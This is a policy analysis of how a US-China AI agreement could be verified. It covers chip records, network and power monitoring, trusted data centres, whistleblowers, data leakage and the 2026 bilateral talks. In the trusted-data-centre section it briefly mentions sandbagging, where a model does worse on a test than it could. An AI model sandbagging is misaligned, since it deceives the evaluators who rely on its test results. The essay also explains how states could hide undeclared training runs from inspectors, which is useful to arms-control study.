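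### Negotiating slower than the technology

Arms treaties take years. Bush proposed Open Skies in 1989, and the treaty took effect in 2002. If the compute a model needs keeps halving every eight months as methods improve, a model that needed the full permitted amount at the start of a three-year negotiation would need only about a twenty-third of it by the end. Daley also points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute to answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

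Negotiators could deal with part of this problem by letting a technical body lower the threshold regularly. Baker and colleagues argue that a severe threat can bring quick cooperation, even between rivals, and cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the first nuclear test-ban treaty, signed ten months after the missile crisis, left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. Inspection takes a long time to negotiate, and a frightened government may prefer the agreement it can finish soonest.

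### Checking a computation without seeing it

Inspectors enforcing Daley's agreement would have to establish that the runs a developer declared were what it said they were, and that there were no others, at known data centres or hidden ones. Baker and colleagues divide the task this way and limit it to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They look for methods that would work even against a state determined to cheat, and that would not expose that state's models, data or code.

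| Design | What it would check | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept by AI chips | Which code and models the chips ran | Chips that both sides can trust |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Reliable analysis and vetted devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the site's full capacity | Better estimates of how efficiently chips work |
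| Jointly trusted data centre | Whether models and records pass agreed tests | Construction, and hardware both sides have examined |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any part of a declaration | Little new technology, but evidence that they work |

*Records kept by chips.* Many AI chips already have security features that could help inspectors. These features can block startup with unapproved software, keep a model encrypted in memory, and sign a statement of which code the chip ran. Under an agreement, the chip would also log traces of its work. The developer could give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each trace, from which nobody could reconstruct the model. Inspectors would later choose some traces at random, and a trusted computer would repeat those parts of the training to check whether the results matched.

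This method could give the most exact evidence, but both governments would have to trust the chips. China might suspect that an American chip contained a backdoor, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese chip had been built to report false data. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop ways of scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the published design. States might also have to replace many of the chips they already own.

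*Network monitoring.* Thousands of chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data. Devices on the cables between them could intercept this traffic and compare it with what the declared job should produce. Engineers might be able to add such devices to existing clusters, so neither country would have to trust the other's chips. Nobody yet knows how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work, and the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. The devices would carry some of the developer's most valuable data, so both sides would want to take them apart before anyone switched them on.

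*Power meters.* Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity readings could identify a disguised job, so Baker and colleagues would rely less on the meters. The developer would declare all its jobs, a trusted computer would repeat parts of them to check that they were genuine, and inspectors would compare the total computation declared with what the site could have done in the same period.

The weak point is efficiency, because AI chips never work at their full theoretical speed. Suppose Huawei's site at Horinger declared 90 days of work at 35 per cent of that speed, but its chips reached 40 per cent. The declared work would have taken only seven-eighths of that time, leaving enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations. Inspectors who could not tell 35 per cent from 40 would miss this extra work.

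Suppose a treaty between two countries forbids the wide release of any model until it has passed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. The developer would send an encrypted copy to a jointly trusted data centre, whose machines and software engineers from both countries had examined. The machines would run the test, report a pass or a failure, and delete the copy, so no inspector would see the weights.

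Harack and colleagues combine such a centre, possibly in a neutral country, with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. The devices would record what happened, and the trusted machines would analyse the records without showing them to either side. But a centre that received both countries' best models would be an extraordinary target for thieves. Guarding it well would also not solve the problem of *sandbagging*, when a model does worse on a test than it could. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended difficulties of testing models.

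Interviews and whistleblower programmes are the verification methods closest to being ready. Inspectors could question employees separately and look for contradictions, and a treaty could protect people who reported violations confidentially. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are ready to implement, but that their effect is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

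Hardening a laboratory against foreign spies would weaken this method, the form of inspection that governments could introduce soonest, because fewer people would know the whole project. If 200 people know of a secret training run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. If only 20 know, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

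### How soon the designs could work

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they introduced them now, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions: that a developer can spread its training across small sites, that AI methods improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover even that work. A scheme that works on paper under these assumptions deserves some confidence, but engineers still have to build it and let well-funded opponents try to defeat it.

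Baker and colleagues are also hopeful. They interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expect that states could evade the chip records, network devices and sensors until much more research is done. In the meantime, a government would have to rely mostly on employees, its own intelligence and satellite pictures. It could use these to look for a hidden data centre or a suspicious purchase, but they would give it little assurance about a single training run at a known site.

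### When the compliance data becomes intelligence

Daley argues that better analysis will make even limited inspection data more revealing. Suppose each large site reports weekly whether it is running a job above the agreed threshold. A single report reveals almost nothing, but a year of reports from every site shows a rival when large runs began and ended, and perhaps which ones stopped early. The rival can combine these reports with power use, job advertisements and published research to estimate when the next model is due. Interruptions may also reveal how reliable the country's computing is.

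The developer also has to consider that a rival can store the answers and study them years later with AI systems that do not yet exist. Soviet officials at Votkinsk had a similar reason to worry about X-ray images on tape, but an image of one missile could reveal only a limited amount, while a long series of reports can reveal more with each one added.

Daley expects this to set off a loop in which a government that fears what its data will reveal provides less of it, leaving the other side less sure of compliance. The other side then improves its analysis and asks for more access, which makes the first government even more cautious. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand a standard that no inspection could meet. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

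His main remedy is a requirement he calls *filterability*. Engineers should design each monitoring system so that it separates the evidence of compliance from everything else. The host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than trust inspectors to ignore what they should not see. Testers should also try to extract secrets by repeating their questions and combining the answers with other information.

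The requirement is sensible, but it conflicts with the need for early warning. A site that reported every three months would hide the start and end of its runs much better than one that reported weekly. It could also finish a 90-day run and copy the model before the report arrived. Daley himself says a system that detects a forbidden run only at that stage provides information but no warning. Negotiators would have to decide how much secrecy to give up to get earlier warning.

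The idea that filtering can work against a hostile state is still conjecture, as Daley acknowledges. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is encouraging, but a treaty would have to cover many sites for years. No filter could stop an intelligence agency from combining the permitted answers with what its own spies had found.

The United States broke a similar loop in 1987 by dropping its demand for anywhere, anytime inspection, but it could tolerate missing a few secret SS-20 missiles. A government that feared that one secret training run might put a rival permanently ahead would find such uncertainty much harder to accept.

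### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry said it was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times. Bessent led the American side and He Lifeng, a vice-premier, led the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. That the two governments chose an economic forum suggests that neither was preparing for arms control.

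After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the two governments published almost identical promises, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in or by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither government promised to limit AI or allow inspections.

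The incident channel addresses the danger that one government could mistake an accidental intrusion into its infrastructure by the other's AI agents for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times, asked how either government could show that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A telephone line would let Washington tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, but Beijing would also want evidence. If the two sides agreed in advance which records to hand over after an incident, the channel would become a modest form of cooperative monitoring.

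Some Chinese participants seem to want the channel to develop in that direction. Before the November round, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides might discuss what counts as a major risk and which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences if a government failed to report. Agreements ordinarily include such terms, but each government would still be reporting on itself.

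In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could help prepare for a jointly trusted data centre, which would need tests that both sides accepted. But neither government would have to reveal how any model performed in order to share its testing methods.

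Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used broader wording, quoting Xi as saying the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

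TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. Monitoring it would be exceptionally hard, because a satellite can photograph a missile launch but not the person or program that ordered it, and inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret software either country owns. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work. The leaders may have agreed on this rule partly because neither had to prove compliance.

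The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The two countries continued to compete during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

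### Domestic oversight and a rival's inspectors

American companies have gone further in accepting outsiders from their own country. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

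These arrangements may make American laboratories safer, but they do not give the Chinese government the information it would want. An American evaluator can warn the company, the public or the US government. The Chinese government did not choose the evaluator, cannot check the findings and has no reason to assume that anyone would tell it about a secret military project. A company also takes a much smaller risk in sharing its secrets with an evaluator it trusts than with an official from a rival state.

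Admitting domestic evaluators could still prepare a laboratory for foreign inspectors. Martin Marietta rehearsed its INF inspection several times before the Soviet team arrived. A developer that already admits outsiders has to decide which rooms they may enter, what its staff may tell them and which records can prove a claim without revealing a method. It would have fewer of these decisions to rush if its government later signed an inspection treaty.

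### What would turn pressure into agreement

An early sign of change would be growing doubt in Washington about who was ahead. American intelligence agencies might begin to disagree widely about Chinese models, as they did about Soviet missiles in 1960 and 1961, and officials might say openly that spying no longer gave enough warning. Larger budgets for spying or for new data centres would show that the government had noticed the problem but chosen a response other than inspection. A request for reciprocal access would be much better evidence that secrecy was pushing the government towards inspection.

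Both governments would also have to conclude that they could survive what inspectors learned. Joint experiments could help them decide this before either side committed to anything. For example, American and Chinese engineers might fit monitoring devices to a small cluster, then have one team try to hide a training run and another try to steal information through the devices. Daley cites as a precedent an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that governments later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises.

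After that, the evidence would appear in laws and budgets. Congress would have to allow foreign inspectors into private data centres, or at least require the owners to install the devices. China would have to do the same for its companies and for any government sites the agreement covered. The first exchange would probably be small, such as notice of large training runs or records from an incident. Each side would want to see whether the other used the information for anything else.

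Even detailed bargaining would not guarantee a treaty, as negotiators showed in 1963 when they disagreed over whether a test ban should allow three inspections or seven. The two governments would have to agree on the smallest undeclared training run that inspectors must be able to detect and how quickly they must report it. They would also need a agreed response, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets, that could begin before the developer finished training the model.
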